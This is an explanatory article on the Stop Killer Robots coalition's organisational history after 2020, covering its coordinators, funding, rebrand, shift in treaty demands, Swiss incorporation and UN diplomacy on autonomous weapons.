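# Stop Killer Robots after 2020: how the campaign became independent and how Human Rights Watch's role changed

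## How the campaign was run before 2021

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It was called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until 2021. New York-based Human Rights Watch (HRW) brought the founders together in 2012 and supplied the campaign's coordinator for its first eight years.

Human Rights Watch's (HRW) overview, *Killer Robots*, defines autonomous weapons systems as weapons that select targets and apply force to them based on sensor processing rather than human input. Some have existed for years, with limits on their type, range and period of operation. The campaign initially focused more narrowly on "fully autonomous" weapons, which would select and attack targets without human intervention and which HRW still described in 2013 as potential future weapons. It wanted a pre-emptive ban on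 developing, producing or using them, through an international treaty and national laws. Campaigners also sought a positive requirement for "meaningful human control", meaning that a person must understand and direct a use of force.

Since 2014 states have discussed killer robots in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members ban or restrict particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block what the rest want. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia, the United States, Australia, Israel and South Korea dismissed the calls for negotiations, and the year ended with an agreement to continue talking, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021). Because diplomacy this slow requires campaigners who can attend meetings for years, someone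 has to direct them, employ them and pay for their flights.

### Founding and launch

In October 2012 HRW invited a dozen activists from a handful of NGOs to talk about military investment in artificial intelligence, as Mary Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton*. She was advocacy director of HRW's Arms Division, which works on weapons. Representatives of seven organisations met in New York on 19 October and agreed to set up a campaign. That date comes from the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013). *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, by the political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), gives 17 November instead. The campaign's date is probably right, because it was published only six months after the meeting.

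HRW convened the group, but Article 36, a small British organisation that works on harm from weapons, had publicly called for a ban first, in March 2012. At HRW the subject had appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011 and then circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency", as Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen. HRW moved quickly after Article 36's call. On 19 November 2012 it published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, a 50-page report arguing that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to meet the laws of war and would leave it unclear who was legally responsible for their actions.

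The public launch followed in London on 23 April 2013, a day after a conference of 60 people from 33 NGOs. Nine member organisations formed the Steering Committee, which governs the campaign. Human Rights Watch (2013) called itself the "initial coordinator" in its launch statement, and the campaign used the same phrase for Wareham. The word "initial" suggests that the founders did not mean the arrangement to be permanent, though it lasted until March 2021.

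### Who did what in 2020

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020*, which covers the year to March 2021, shows that the campaign had divided its work among several organisations. Between them they filled five roles that any coalition needs and that an ordinary registered charity fills by itself: coordinating the work from day to day, governing (taking decisions that bind the whole coalition), employing staff, holding money, and signing contracts as a legal entity.

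| Function | Who held it in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Daily coordination | Mary Wareham of HRW |
| Governance | A Steering Committee of eleven member organisations, ten after December |
| Employment | HRW for Wareham; Mines Action Canada for the campaign's own staff |
| Custody of money | Mines Action Canada; HRW for the charitable giving programme only |
| Legal personality | None of the campaign's own; Mines Action Canada acted as legal sponsor |

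The Steering Committee was responsible for membership, small grants, finance and personnel, and for guidance on policy and strategy. It adopted its rules at the 2013 launch and revised them from time to time, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018). HRW and Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the campaign, both had seats, so the two organisations that provided services to the coalition also helped to oversee those services. By March 2021 the committee governed a coalition of 174 organisations in 66 countries.

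The coordinator's post belonged primarily to an organisation rather than a person. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) lists HRW as coordinator, "specifically" Wareham. On paper, another member could take over the post without changing the structure. In a later recruitment notice, Stop Killer Robots (2023) likened its structure, with a steering committee and a coordinator from a member organisation, to that of other coalitions in humanitarian disarmament, the movement to outlaw weapons because of the harm they do to people.

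Wareham worked from HRW's office in Washington, while the outreach manager was based at Mines Action Canada in Ottawa and the media manager in Geneva, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *About us* page at the time. All the staff reported to Wareham, according to the campaign's *Defending multilateralism in 2019* (2019). Mines Action Canada handled human resources and finance, an arrangement that Stop Killer Robots described in its 2025 annual report as it was ending. Staff employed through Mines Action Canada therefore took daily direction from an HRW employee.

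### Fiscal sponsorship and the money

The campaign described itself in its 2018 report as an "ad hoc global coalition" and not an independently registered entity. It therefore used fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered organisation receives and manages money for an unregistered project and can sign agreements that the project cannot. Mines Action Canada, a registered non-profit corporation, was the fiscal sponsor for the campaign's main funds and was also the campaign's legal sponsor.

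Human Rights Watch's sponsorship covered much less. The organization said on its donation page that it was the fiscal sponsor of the campaign's "charitable program" and that gifts made there would pay for joint campaigning. Human Rights Watch is tax exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which generally lets American donors deduct their gifts. An unregistered coalition could not have offered donors this deduction by itself.

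Donations brought in very little money. The campaign's revenue for the year to 31 March 2021 was 1,164,929 (the accounts do not state a currency), of which 1,133,336, or 97 per cent, came from foundations. The accounts list 690 under donations, and the rest came from other grants and interest. The text of the annual report instead gives US$670 for online donations, including gifts from salaries through the workplace-giving platform Benevity. The difference is unexplained.

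Most of the campaign's funding came from private individuals, so the label "foundations" is slightly misleading. An anonymous group of donors in Geneva gave money to the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which passed it on to Mines Action Canada, where the campaign's treasurer oversaw its use. The accounts presumably record only the transfer from the foundation to Mines Action Canada. The donors first appeared in the 2018 report, when their gifts enabled the campaign to raise the 1.2 million it had budgeted for 2019 (the report gives the currency as "USD/CHF"). Earlier contributions were much smaller: $25,000 from the Network for Social Change in the 2015 financial year, $25,000 from the Oak Foundation in 2017, and €6,500 in September 2018 from Austria, the first government to contribute.

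Spending in the year to March 2021 came to 1,117,869. The largest share, 428,660, went on national, regional and thematic programmes, which worked mainly through small grants to member organisations. Another 380,578 went to the outreach team. International and regional meetings cost 21,680, down from 314,485 the year before, because the pandemic had shut most of them down. HRW paid Wareham, so these figures probably leave out her salary and understate the cost of running the campaign.

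From 2018 on, the evidence indicates that HRW neither held the main funds nor employed campaign staff other than Wareham. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that it had no dedicated staff until 2018 and that Wareham, who was on HRW's payroll, had serviced it until then. The first person it hired, in June 2018, worked from Mines Action Canada. The same report names Mines Action Canada as fiscal and legal sponsor and HRW as "host and coordinator", with fiscal sponsorship only of charitable giving in the United States. The years from 2013 to 2017 are less certain. The report lists the two early foundation grants without naming the account that received them. Other HRW employees certainly did campaign work in those years, including the contact for international media at the 2013 launch, but HRW was lending them as a member of the campaign rather than keeping a separate campaign staff.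 Some early recruits, including the first project officer, had worked at HRW before, but that does not make them HRW's employees.

### What a large host gave the campaign, and what it cost

Wareham remembers starting with "no allies, endorsers, funds, media profile, staff, website". HRW could supply several of these. On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that HRW would bring visibility and legitimacy to a somewhat fringe issue. In her research, the presence or absence of HRW and the International Committee of the Red Cross was the most important factor in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. She also expected HRW to bring its old partners from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, which it did.

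Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that large organisations have quite so much power. In their account, HRW and the Red Cross often wait until smaller groups have given an issue some momentum, then join to avoid losing influence over it. The order of events in 2012, with Article 36 ahead of HRW, fits their view better. But the two accounts disagree mostly about who starts a campaign, and both are consistent with HRW having made this one bigger than Article 36 could have alone.

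Access and staff time are easier to document. Wareham held consultations with Google before the company pledged in 2018 not to design or deploy artificial intelligence for weapons, although protests by Google's own employees clearly played a large part in that decision. In September 2019 she met Japan's foreign minister. In April 2020 Germany hosted an online forum for 63 countries, where Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at HRW and Harvard, presented the elements the campaign wanted in a treaty. Four months later HRW published a survey of the positions of 97 countries. A coalition with three or four staff would have struggled to produce such work itself.

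The campaign also took on some of its host's habits. Carpenter noted that HRW's mandate obliges it to argue from human rights and humanitarian law, and that its culture favours the protection of civilians. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen go further, arguing that HRW and Article 36 moved early to win "issue-control", the power to decide how others treat a subject and who works on it. A ban on humanitarian grounds suited what these organisations already knew how to do. Wareham said of HRW, "We don't do arms control." Regulation would have required technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, where the roboticists and philosophers of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had the advantage.

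In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign with the earlier efforts against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They judged its strategy "suboptimal" because campaigners had copied it from fundamentally different cases. Mines have a visible and indiscriminate effect, while autonomy is an abstract feature of many possible weapons and it is much less clear that it must break the laws of war. They wanted the campaign to argue from human dignity, ask for an obligation to keep human control instead of a ban, and press for majority voting inside the CCW.

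Human Rights Watch (HRW) was less responsible for the campaign's strategy than the criticism might suggest. By the 2013 launch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control also supported a ban, and the launch statement already contained a moral objection to machines making life-or-death decisions. Nearly all the first Steering Committee members had also worked on landmines, or were led by people who had, so another host from the same circle might well have chosen the same strategy. HRW's position did make this shared approach harder to question, which was a real but smaller problem.

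Because HRW coordinated the campaign, criticism of HRW's work on killer robots also reflected on the campaign. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, relayed an attack by the commentator Greg McNeal on the language of an HRW petition about killer robots. Tom Malinowski of HRW had explained the wording as a "fundraising appeal" meant to build grassroots support, and McNeal replied that HRW's other material on the subject sounded the same.

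The more practical danger was that the campaign depended on so few people. Wareham was coordinator, chief spokesperson and, from 2018, manager of the staff, all through her job at one member organisation. If she left, or if HRW wanted her for something else, the campaign had no director of its own to step in, and it could not count on the other members to fill the gap. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that several organisations on the Steering Committee lent the campaign a well-known name and little else. On the disarmament website of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in June 2017, they counted 228 mentions of "nuclear ban negotiations" and 28 of "killer robots". When they asked Laura Boillot of Article 36, which would take over coordination in March 2021, about her organisation's priorities, she named explosive weapons and a nuclear ban. Wareham also complained to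 them in May 2017 that funding was "dropping off", more than a year before the Geneva donors appeared.

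## The change of coordinator, name and message in 2021

The campaign began to rewrite its message while Wareham was still coordinator. In November 2020 it produced a statement of its vision and values, which opens with regret that the world needs such a campaign. Wareham (2020) was already using the same first line on 2 November, in *Statement by Campaign Coordinator Mary Wareham, Human Rights Watch*.

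In Stop Killer Robots' *Our Vision and Values*, the treaty the founders had wanted is one part of a much wider programme. The campaign also aims to build social norms against "autonomous killing by machine in warfare, policing, border control and other circumstances", challenge inequalities that technology reproduces, and counter "digital dehumanisation". Isabelle Jones, the campaign's outreach manager, explained that term in *Digital Dehumanisation* in early 2021. She wrote that killer robots would process people rather than see them, matching their bodies and behaviour against patterns. She placed such weapons at the far end of a range that also includes facial recognition and predictive policing.

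Some of this came out of the campaign's work on racism. In May 2020 it set up a working group on intersectionality, the way race, gender, disability and other grounds for discrimination combine. A month later it declared support for the Black Lives Matter protesters and admitted that civil society, itself included, had failed to address racism in its own structures. In Stop Killer Robots' *Demanding the Future We Want* (2021), media manager Clare Conboy credits campaigners, especially those of colour, with showing the importance of the social setting in which people design and use these weapons.

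### The handover to Article 36

Wareham stepped down as coordinator in March 2021, a year after the pandemic closed her office, and went home to New Zealand. She wrote that the return was "long-planned" and that the pandemic had only hastened it. She stayed at HRW, where she expected to keep working on the issue, and said she was confident in the campaign's "talented staff team", which was taking over from her.

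A farewell message is unlikely to mention a quarrel, so her account can't rule one out. But the timing supports her account. The campaign hired its first government relations manager, Ousman Noor, in September 2020, and its annual report describes that year's staff changes as the start of a new organisational structure, so some of the preparation was under way six months before she left.

Her message does not mention Article 36, which took over coordination that month. Richard Moyes, its managing director and co-founder, became campaign coordinator and held the post until 2024, according to Article 36. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* describes Article 36 as a specialist organisation with experience of developing two treaties and two political declarations on weapons and the protection of civilians. Like HRW, Article 36 had co-founded the campaign and had a seat on its Steering Committee.

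Wareham could leave it out because the plan was for the coordinator to be less visible. Until then Wareham had been the chief spokesperson. Under the new approach, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called "one voice, many faces", the coalition would keep a common position, but more people would speak for it. Three managers took more direct charge of the work, with guidance from Article 36. Jones handled membership and outreach, Noor handled relations with governments, and Conboy handled the media and the campaign's public profile.

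The campaign presented these changes to its members at a half-day online meeting on 24 March 2021. All three managers spoke in their larger roles. Jones opened the meeting, Conboy explained the vision statement and Noor discussed the prospects for a treaty. Moyes thanked Wareham for keeping people believing that a treaty was possible, and she replied that the campaign had gone "from zero to hero".

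One passage of the campaign's annual report dates this meeting to 24 March 2020. This must be a mistake, because the report's highlights page gives March 2021 and the meeting included a farewell to Wareham, which would not have been held a year early. The highlights page also says more than 160 people attended, while the later passage and the campaign's article about the meeting say more than 180.

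The handover moved one job from one member organisation to another. The campaign's fiscal sponsorship and legal status stayed as they were.

### A shorter name and a new look

Seven months later, in October 2021, the campaign launched a new brand, with a redesigned website and a video. It dropped "Campaign to" from its name and became Stop Killer Robots. As an unregistered coalition, it had no legal name to change, so the new name affected only how it presented itself.

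The fullest description of the rebrand comes from Fat Beehive, the agency that did it. Its *Stop Killer Robots* describes the old brand as "dated", with a dystopian feel that appealed only to young men such as gamers. The campaign wanted to reach Gen Z and millennials, who were then between their teens and about forty. The designers studied brands that already appealed to these groups, including the second-hand clothes app Depop and the oat-drink maker Oatly. They drew a round logo that works as a full stop and alludes to the peace symbol, in eight languages and six colours, and chose two typefaces to suggest a human and a robot voice. They also worked on the campaign's message and tone.

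The agency is advertising its own work, so it has reason to make the old brand look bad. It gives no figures on who followed the campaign before or after the rebrand. The campaign itself said the new brand would make automated harm, digital dehumanisation and autonomy in weapons "accessible issues" for the public, politicians and the media.

The old name remained in use after the rebrand. The annual report that announces the change still describes the Steering Committee as overseeing the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) signed a letter to the British government for the steering committee of the "UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". One of the signatories, Elizabeth Minor, worked for Article 36, which was then coordinating the international campaign. By contrast, Jones had written "the campaign to Stop Killer Robots", with a small c, months before the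 rebrand. HRW now also uses the new name for earlier years. Its staff biography, *Mary Wareham*, states that she coordinated the "Stop Killer Robots campaign" from 2012.

The campaign name used in a document is therefore not a reliable sign of its date. The campaign's own media page also states that Stop Killer Robots "formed in October 2021". This is presumably a typing error for 2012, but a reader who trusts it would mistake the rebrand for the founding.

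### What had already changed

In October 2019 the campaign told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that its members were "working to preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons" (Stop Killer Robots, 2019). It now describes its goal as a treaty to "prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems". Most of this change came before the new coordinator and the new brand.

The first step came only a month after the 2019 speech. Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) still referred to fully autonomous weapons but proposed more than a ban. Stop Killer Robots (2020) described the proposal as a combination of prohibitions and positive obligations, which are duties to act. HRW, which had led the call for a ban, prepared the paper with the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, and so helped to move the campaign beyond a ban alone.

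A year later, Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020) set out a clearer structure, calling for a ban on two kinds of system. The first uses sensors to identify people and automatically apply force to them. The second is beyond meaningful control, either because its workings are too complex for users to understand what it will do or because it changes its mode of operation. All other systems that use sensors to decide where, when and against what to apply force would remain legal, but users would have to specify their targets and limit where and for how long they operate.

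Two existing weapons show the difference this makes. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) describes the Patriot missile-defence system, which is meant for inanimate targets, and the SGR-A1, a stationary sentry weapon for the border between North and South Korea that classifies people as targets. Under the campaign's scheme, an army could probably keep the Patriot, within limits, but it could not let the SGR-A1 fire at people by itself, however accurate the sensors became.

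The policy brief dates from the same month as the vision statement, when HRW still held the coordinator's post, but its last paragraph still uses the old wording about working to ban fully autonomous weapons. The word "fully" disappeared gradually. By the 2021 annual report, the campaign's mission was to secure a treaty against autonomous weapons that "would target humans" or operate without meaningful human control.

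Concern about police use of autonomous weapons also predates the rebrand. When Amnesty International backed the campaign, Rasha Abdul-Rahim complained that people had "largely overlooked" the likelihood of such use, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*. The vision statement made this one member's concern an aim of the whole coalition. With the rebrand, Stop Killer Robots brought it to ordinary visitors to its website, warning that killer robots "won't just be limited to the battlefield" and summing up its case as "Less autonomy. More humanity." So the rebrand changed the name, the look, the intended audience and the prominence of certain ideas, but very little of what the campaign asked governments to do.

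### "Escape the Scan"

The campaign soon tried out its new style in public with "Escape the Scan", an augmented-reality filter for Instagram and Facebook that laid computer graphics over a live camera picture. The filter imitated facial recognition and movement sensors, and users tried to escape by moving before time ran out. Amnesty International (2021) announced it on 2 November, although the campaign's annual report dates the launch to October. For two weeks, shoppers at Westfield Stratford City in London could also try a large version. Amnesty was on the campaign's Steering Committee, so this was a joint action within the coalition rather than a new alliance.

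According to Stop Killer Robots (2021), the filter was meant to raise awareness among a wider audience and use their support to press for political change through a petition for new international law. The petition gathered 17,000 signatures in four weeks. The annual report, which runs to March 2022, gives a total of more than 20,000, so most signatories seem to have signed in those four weeks.

The petition's 17,000 signatures are a respectable number for a coalition with so small a staff, but they are weak evidence that the rebrand worked. The petition was on Amnesty's website as well as the campaign's, and Amnesty had its own supporters. The campaign has not published how many signatures came through the filter, how old the signatories were or how many had never heard of killer robots before. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the new style reached its intended young audience.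 The signatures also don't show that anyone put pressure on a government. A petition of this size was unlikely to change the outcome of the CCW's review conference, held in December while the petition was still open. The conference failed to agree on new rules after opposition from Russia and the United States, as recorded in Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

The tone is also odd. According to Fat Beehive, the campaign wanted to get away from dystopia, but its first big action returned to it. Amnesty advertised a "terrifying glimpse of the future" and a "nightmare scenario", while Stop Killer Robots called the filter "a bit of fun" with a serious point.

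### Do the changes answer the critics?

The rebrand kept "killer robots", the two words that scholars had criticised most. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer accepted that the term is simple and attracts the media. But they thought it made the problem sound like science fiction, which lets opponents of a treaty dismiss the talks as premature speculation about weapons that do not exist.

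Some evidence suggests that the name doesn't hurt the campaign with the public. On Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reported a survey experiment in which 500 Americans answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 answered the same question about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to their opinions. This doesn't settle the matter, because Rosert and Sauer were also worried about diplomats. Russia, Israel and the United States were calling a treaty premature in 2021, but they were also investing in the technology and would probably have objected whatever the campaign was called.

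On substance, the campaign moved much closer to its critics. Rosert and Sauer had argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the objection that these weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers no longer applies once engineers build one that can. A ban on targeting people on grounds of human dignity avoids this problem because it does not depend on how well the machine performs. The 2020 policy brief also largely meets their objection that autonomy is not a category of weapon in the way landmines are, since it starts from what sensors do and urges states not to spend time negotiating definitions. The campaign followed their advice only in part, adding an obligation to keep human control without giving up the ban. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* had already cited the 2019 treaty paper as a sign that the campaign was beginning to accept a positive obligation.

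Solovyeva and Hynek are more critical. They saw no "substantial change in the Campaign's message" after a decade, although they noted the move from "fully autonomous" to "autonomous". This is fair about the central moral claim, that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, but the treaty the campaign was proposing had changed substantially. Their main charge is "over-securitization", meaning that a threat is made to look more urgent than experts would judge it to be. They argue that each new ally or issue campaigners attach to killer robots brings more support but also more oversimplification, until the campaign loses its focus.

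By that standard, the new message made things worse. A campaign about weapons had taken on policing, border control, racism and the automation of daily life, which gave governments that wanted to avoid a treaty more to dispute. Campaigners kept most of these topics out of the negotiations, at least at first. Their policy brief for CCW diplomats in November 2020, the same month as the vision statement, does not mention police or borders.

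## How the campaign got its own staff, youth network, director and legal status

After the rebrand, Stop Killer Robots still had no legal status of its own. It had found its first full-time employee in June 2018, but it didn't begin to operate as an organisation that could pay its own staff until August 2025.

### Staff

That first employee was Isabelle Jones, whose previous employers included Human Rights Watch, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*. Clare Conboy joined the same year. From September 2020, Ousman Noor, the government relations manager, worked for the campaign in Geneva. This was useful immediately, because the pandemic kept most campaigners away from that month's CCW meeting and Noor was one of the few people from civil society who attended in person.

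In 2021 the staff grew to eight, including a new research team under Catherine Connolly. The team officially launched in 2022 as Automated Decision Research, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022*. Its main product is an online record of where each government stands on a treaty. The record covered 135 countries by March 2023 and all 193 UN members two years later. HRW, the campaign's host, had tracked government positions in 2020, but the campaign could now do this itself. As a result, most figures for how many states want a treaty come from the campaign's own researchers.

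The team has since shrunk. In autumn 2026 the website of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed five staff and a communications consultant. An earlier version of the page, from August 2025 or later, also listed Jones, by then head of government relations, and the researchers Gugu Dube and Sai Bourothu. The newer page omits all three without explanation. Of the three managers who took on larger roles when Wareham left, only Conboy remains. The campaign still recruits from its members. Elizabeth Minor, the head of policy, came from Article 36 in August 2025. The campaign describes its secretariat as Geneva-based, but only the director works there. Three of the others live in London and one in Ontario.

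### The Youth Network

The campaign launched its Youth Network on 12 August 2020, fourteen months before the rebrand. The network is for students, volunteers and young professionals under 30 who are not otherwise affiliated with a member organisation. Because the coalition's members are organisations, a student who cared about the subject previously had no obvious way to take part.

Much of the network's work is writing. Its members write blog posts for UN Disarmament Week, and in 2025 they contributed to a UN report on military artificial intelligence and presented a poster at a conference of the UN's disarmament research institute. Some young campaigners also meet diplomats. In April 2024 the campaign and two of its member organisations paid for ten youth delegates to attend an intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna.

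The youth network grew slowly at first. It had 67 members in March 2024, which the campaign said was an increase of more than 123 per cent in a year, so it must have had about 30 in March 2023, two and a half years after its launch. It then grew to 154 members in 50 countries by March 2025 and 210 in 53 countries by the end of 2025. The October 2021 rebrand was meant to attract young people, but most of the growth came more than two years later, so it is hard to attribute the growth to the rebrand. The network is also thinly spread, with about four members per country.

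### A year without a coordinator

Article 36 stopped coordinating the campaign in January 2024, when Richard Moyes stepped down, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023*, which covers the year to March 2024. Noor left the same month. The campaign did not name a new coordinator. Steering Committee members jointly coordinated the staff, and a director did not arrive until January 2025.

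The campaign has not published who made its daily decisions that year. Maria Pia Devoto, the committee's chair, signed the next annual report, and Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control spoke on the BBC as vice-chair, so they were the closest the campaign had to leaders.

With experienced staff, a committee was evidently able to keep a campaign of this size going through a busy 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* describes the Vienna conference, which Austria hosted for 144 states, as the largest meeting on autonomous weapons outside the UN. The campaign lobbied for wide attendance and held its own forum alongside the conference, for which 180 people registered. It also supported the first African intergovernmental meeting on the subject, in Sierra Leone, where West African states called for a binding treaty.

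Stop Killer Robots still wanted a single leader. Its *Job Description*, with an application deadline of 6 September 2024, advertised for an executive director who would raise money, manage the staff and develop the strategy. The director would also be the "primary spokesperson" and the coalition's "go-to" person. This partly reversed the "one voice, many faces" approach of 2021, though the director would also have to make sure campaigners from different regions and backgrounds spoke for the coalition.

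The director runs the campaign, but the member organisations can still decide its direction and who leads it. The director reports directly to the Steering Committee, whose finance subcommittee helps to prepare the annual budget. The committee also takes part in staff appraisals, and the director must seek its guidance "as necessary" to keep staff and committee united. The first contract was for one year, with the possibility of an extension.

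Nicole van Rooijen took the job in January 2025. She had spent more than a decade at the International Committee of the Red Cross, most recently as head of protection for Asia and the Pacific, after postings that included Afghanistan, Colombia and Gaza. She was the first leader the campaign had recruited itself, since HRW had supplied Wareham and Article 36 had supplied Moyes.

### The Swiss association

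One task in the job description was to "finalize the incorporation" of Stop Killer Robots as a Swiss non-profit. The campaign's own reports conflict on when that happened. In its report for the year to March 2024, it said it was "not an independently registered entity at this time". A year later, it called itself a non-profit association registered in Geneva. The accounts in its *Annual Report 2025* date the association to 2023, before either statement, but another page of the same report gives 2025 as the year the campaign completed its incorporation.

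These dates fit together if the campaign created the association in 2023 and left it dormant throughout 2024, with no money, staff or activities. Mines Action Canada went on managing the funds and staff contracts until the association began operating in August 2025 and took over this work. The denial in the report to March 2024 was probably carried over from earlier reports, since the previous three contain almost the same sentence. It was also still a fair description of how the campaign worked in practice.

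August 2025 therefore matters more to the campaign's independence than 2023 or January 2025, when van Rooijen started. The association had no operations before August, so it cannot have employed her when she started, and Mines Action Canada presumably did. Stop Killer Robots had expected the association to run independently from the first quarter of 2026, so the handover went slightly faster than planned.

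### Money after 2021

The association's first accounts show income of CHF 1,199,228, of which about 721,000 came from donations and 478,000 from grants. It finished 2025 with a surplus of CHF 734,763, more than 60 per cent of its income. In the year to March 2021, by contrast, the campaign had spent nearly everything it received.

Most of the surplus probably comes from timing. The accounts include only the spending from August to December, about CHF 481,000, because earlier costs appear in other accounts. At that rate, a full year would cost roughly CHF 1.16 million, almost all of the income. Donors may have paid in advance for a longer period, or Mines Action Canada may have passed on money it was still holding. The accounts do not separate new gifts from transfers.

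Staff costs of CHF 105,738 also look low for a team of this size, even over five months. Some people's pay may appear under other headings, such as media or research. The previous financial statement ends in March 2025, so the campaign's annual reports contain no accounts for April to July.

Most of the campaign's money still comes through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, although more recent reports no longer mention the anonymous donors behind the gifts. The campaign said its priority for 2025 was to find other donors and multi-year funding. By autumn 2026 it had support from the city and canton of Geneva, but it has not published how much they give. Losing the foundation would still seriously hurt the campaign, even though it has its own bank account.

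The campaign gives member organisations small grants for work in their own countries. The total amount granted fell sharply after 2022, while the coalition kept growing.

| Year to | Member organisations | Countries | Small grants (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 174 | 66 | 425,100 |
| March 2022 | 183 | 66 | 417,000 |
| March 2023 | 232 | 70 | 309,200 |
| March 2024 | 253 | 70 | 224,900 |
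| March 2025 | 274 | 71 | 232,280 |

Grants fell by 44 per cent between the year ending March 2022 and the year ending March 2025, while membership rose by half. The average per member fell from about $2,300 to about $850, although many members receive no grant. The campaign has not explained the cut, but some of the money may have gone to a larger staff.

The grants pay for work that a small central team could not do. In 2024, for instance, organisers from World BEYOND War asked politicians in Senegal, the Gambia, Togo and Nigeria to sign a pledge to press their governments for a treaty. By March 2025 the pledge had 132 signatories in 17 countries, including the first from Africa and the Middle East.

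Membership reached 301 organisations in 76 countries by the end of 2025. The number of members is a poor measure of the campaign's strength, since a student group counts the same as Avaaz, an online campaigning organisation with nearly 69 million members. Avaaz joined in the year to March 2025.

### A different Steering Committee

In 2020 every member of the Steering Committee was an organisation that the campaign regarded as a founder. The Nobel Women's Initiative left that December, and the Pugwash Conferences, a network of scientists concerned with weapons, left in August 2021, which reduced the committee to nine members. Two more of the older members, the Association for Aid Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, left in 2024. The Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, from Nigeria, and Protection, which works from Egypt and France, replaced them.

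By autumn 2026, Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International had also joined. Seven of the twelve members had been on the committee in 2020, including HRW, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada. These three had hosted, coordinated or financed the campaign's work, and as committee members they still help to supervise its director. They now share that task with more organisations than before, including some from outside the small group of landmine campaigners who started the coalition.

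### The wider mandate of 2025

Privacy International's arrival also fits a change in the campaign's scope. In 2025 the campaign extended its mandate beyond autonomous weapons to AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, and more broadly to the "automation of harm by armed actors". A decision-support system analyses data and recommends a target or an action, but a person decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the system falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

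In Stop Killer Robots' report for 2025, Van Rooijen explained the change through a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without consent and ends when a weapon uses such data to attack a person. The campaign has also discussed Lavender and Habsora, decision-support systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. It launched a statement for investors with the Italian fund manager Etica.

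The campaign has a good reason to look beyond autonomous weapons. If an officer approves a machine's recommendations in seconds, without understanding them, the officer may have little real control, and a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not address that problem. The disadvantage is the loss of focus that Solovyeva and Hynek had warned about. Governments have failed for more than a decade to agree on autonomous weapons and are unlikely to welcome a longer list of issues. The campaign has limited this risk by keeping the treaty on autonomous weapons as its main goal.

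The trend toward a wider mandate began before the new director took over, though she may have pushed for it. Automated Decision Research had been comparing civilian and military uses of AI since 2022.

### Votes in New York and a veto in Geneva

The campaign counted 70 states in favour of a treaty by March 2022, 90 by the end of that year, 117 by March 2024 and more than 120 a year later. Most of this increase came while Article 36 was coordinating the campaign and Mines Action Canada was holding its money. This suggests that the reorganisation was not the main cause. If it had been, support should have grown fastest after the director arrived or the association began work.

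The UN General Assembly votes don't fit that explanation either. In 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a second, with 166 votes in favour, which set up talks in New York the following May. The third received 164 votes in December 2025 and called on CCW members to finish their work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The highest total came in 2024, when the campaign had no coordinator or director. A difference of two votes means very little, and the first figure is from a committee, but the totals show no sign that the new structure increased support.

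Lobbying may still have mattered. Before the 2023 vote, the campaign contacted representatives of 171 states and worked closely with the governments that had proposed the resolution. But Austria led those governments, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly appealed for a treaty by 2026. It is impossible to separate the campaign's influence from theirs, let alone tell how much a new director or a Swiss bank account contributed. These resolutions also asked for much less than a treaty, so voting for them did not commit a government to negotiate one.

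The campaign faced its hardest test in November 2026, at the CCW's seventh review conference in Geneva. By then it had a director, a legal identity and more than 300 members, and the diplomatic position looked promising. In 2025, 46 states had declared that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the "rolling text", a draft of possible treaty elements that the chair of the CCW talks had been revising. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure is lower than the campaign's earlier total of more than 120, presumably because it includes only states taking part in the conference.

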